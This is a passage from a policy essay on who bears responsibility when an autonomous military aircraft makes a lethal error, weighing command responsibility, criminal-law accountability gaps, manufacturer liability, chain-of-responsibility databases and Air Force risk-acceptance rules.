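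Traditionally, the commander is responsible for an error. The US Navy holds a ship's captain responsible for everything the ship does. When the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship in 2017 and seven sailors died, the Navy removed the captain, even though he had been in his cabin at the time. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Jackson, a test pilot quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*, also expects to need a responsible human somewhere in the chain. Holding the commander responsible is a clear rule, and it gives commanders a strong reason for caution. But commanders can do little to examine a learned model, whereas they can question and replace a careless officer.

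It would be particularly unfair to blame a supervisor for failing to stop an attack in time. Kendall has said that a person who tries to intervene in a fight between AI-controlled systems will lose. Deveraux (2026) argues that policy should stop focusing so heavily on what an operator can do after activating the weapon, and should instead define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement and guide commanders on when to activate such weapons. On this view, the commander is responsible for sending the aircraft into an area where allied engineers might be working, but not for the aircraft confusing a bridge with a launch rail.

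Criminal law is unlikely to settle the matter. Heller (2023) separates direct responsibility from command responsibility. Direct responsibility for a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it. Command responsibility applies to leaders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and software cannot commit a crime. An honest error by a certified system may therefore leave nobody to convict, which critics call an accountability gap. One reply is that the gap already exists when people make the error, since US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado's loss. Critics can answer that investigators could at least have questioned the crew that shot it down and found negligence, whereas a program cannot be negligent.

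Cummings proposes making American manufacturers liable for battlefield accidents. This would give them a reason to test more, but also to tell a safety board less. A firm that delivered what its contract specified can fairly reply that the air force wrote the list of vehicles. The case against the firm is much stronger if it knew about the flaw and didn't disclose it.

Conn and colleagues favour a "chain of responsibility", in which everyone who works on or uses the system has a duty to take reasonable care over the safety of their own part. After an accident, investigators look for breaches of that duty. To make this possible, developers would keep a database for each weapon, recording its autonomous functions, their known risks and the people responsible at each stage. This approach would probably identify whoever left allied vehicles off the list, but it does not help when everyone took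 reasonable care and the aircraft still made an error.

Under the US Air Force's rules, a safety board should not treat officials' acceptance of a risk as a cause if they managed the risk properly, quantified it, and accepted it at the right level. An aircraft approved with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 that errs once in 1,000 encounters is performing as the officials who approved it expected. Punishing them for that error would be unreasonable, but they should have to defend in public their decision that the benefit was worth the deaths from such errors. Certification by a named authority makes this possible because it establishes in advance whose decision it is.

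The same rules require officials to reassess their earlier risk decisions each time an event recurs. The first attack on a bridge-layer may be nobody's fault, but once a review has found the flaw, an official who lets the aircraft fly unchanged near allied engineers knowingly accepts the danger to them, much as the Army did with the Patriot before 2003.
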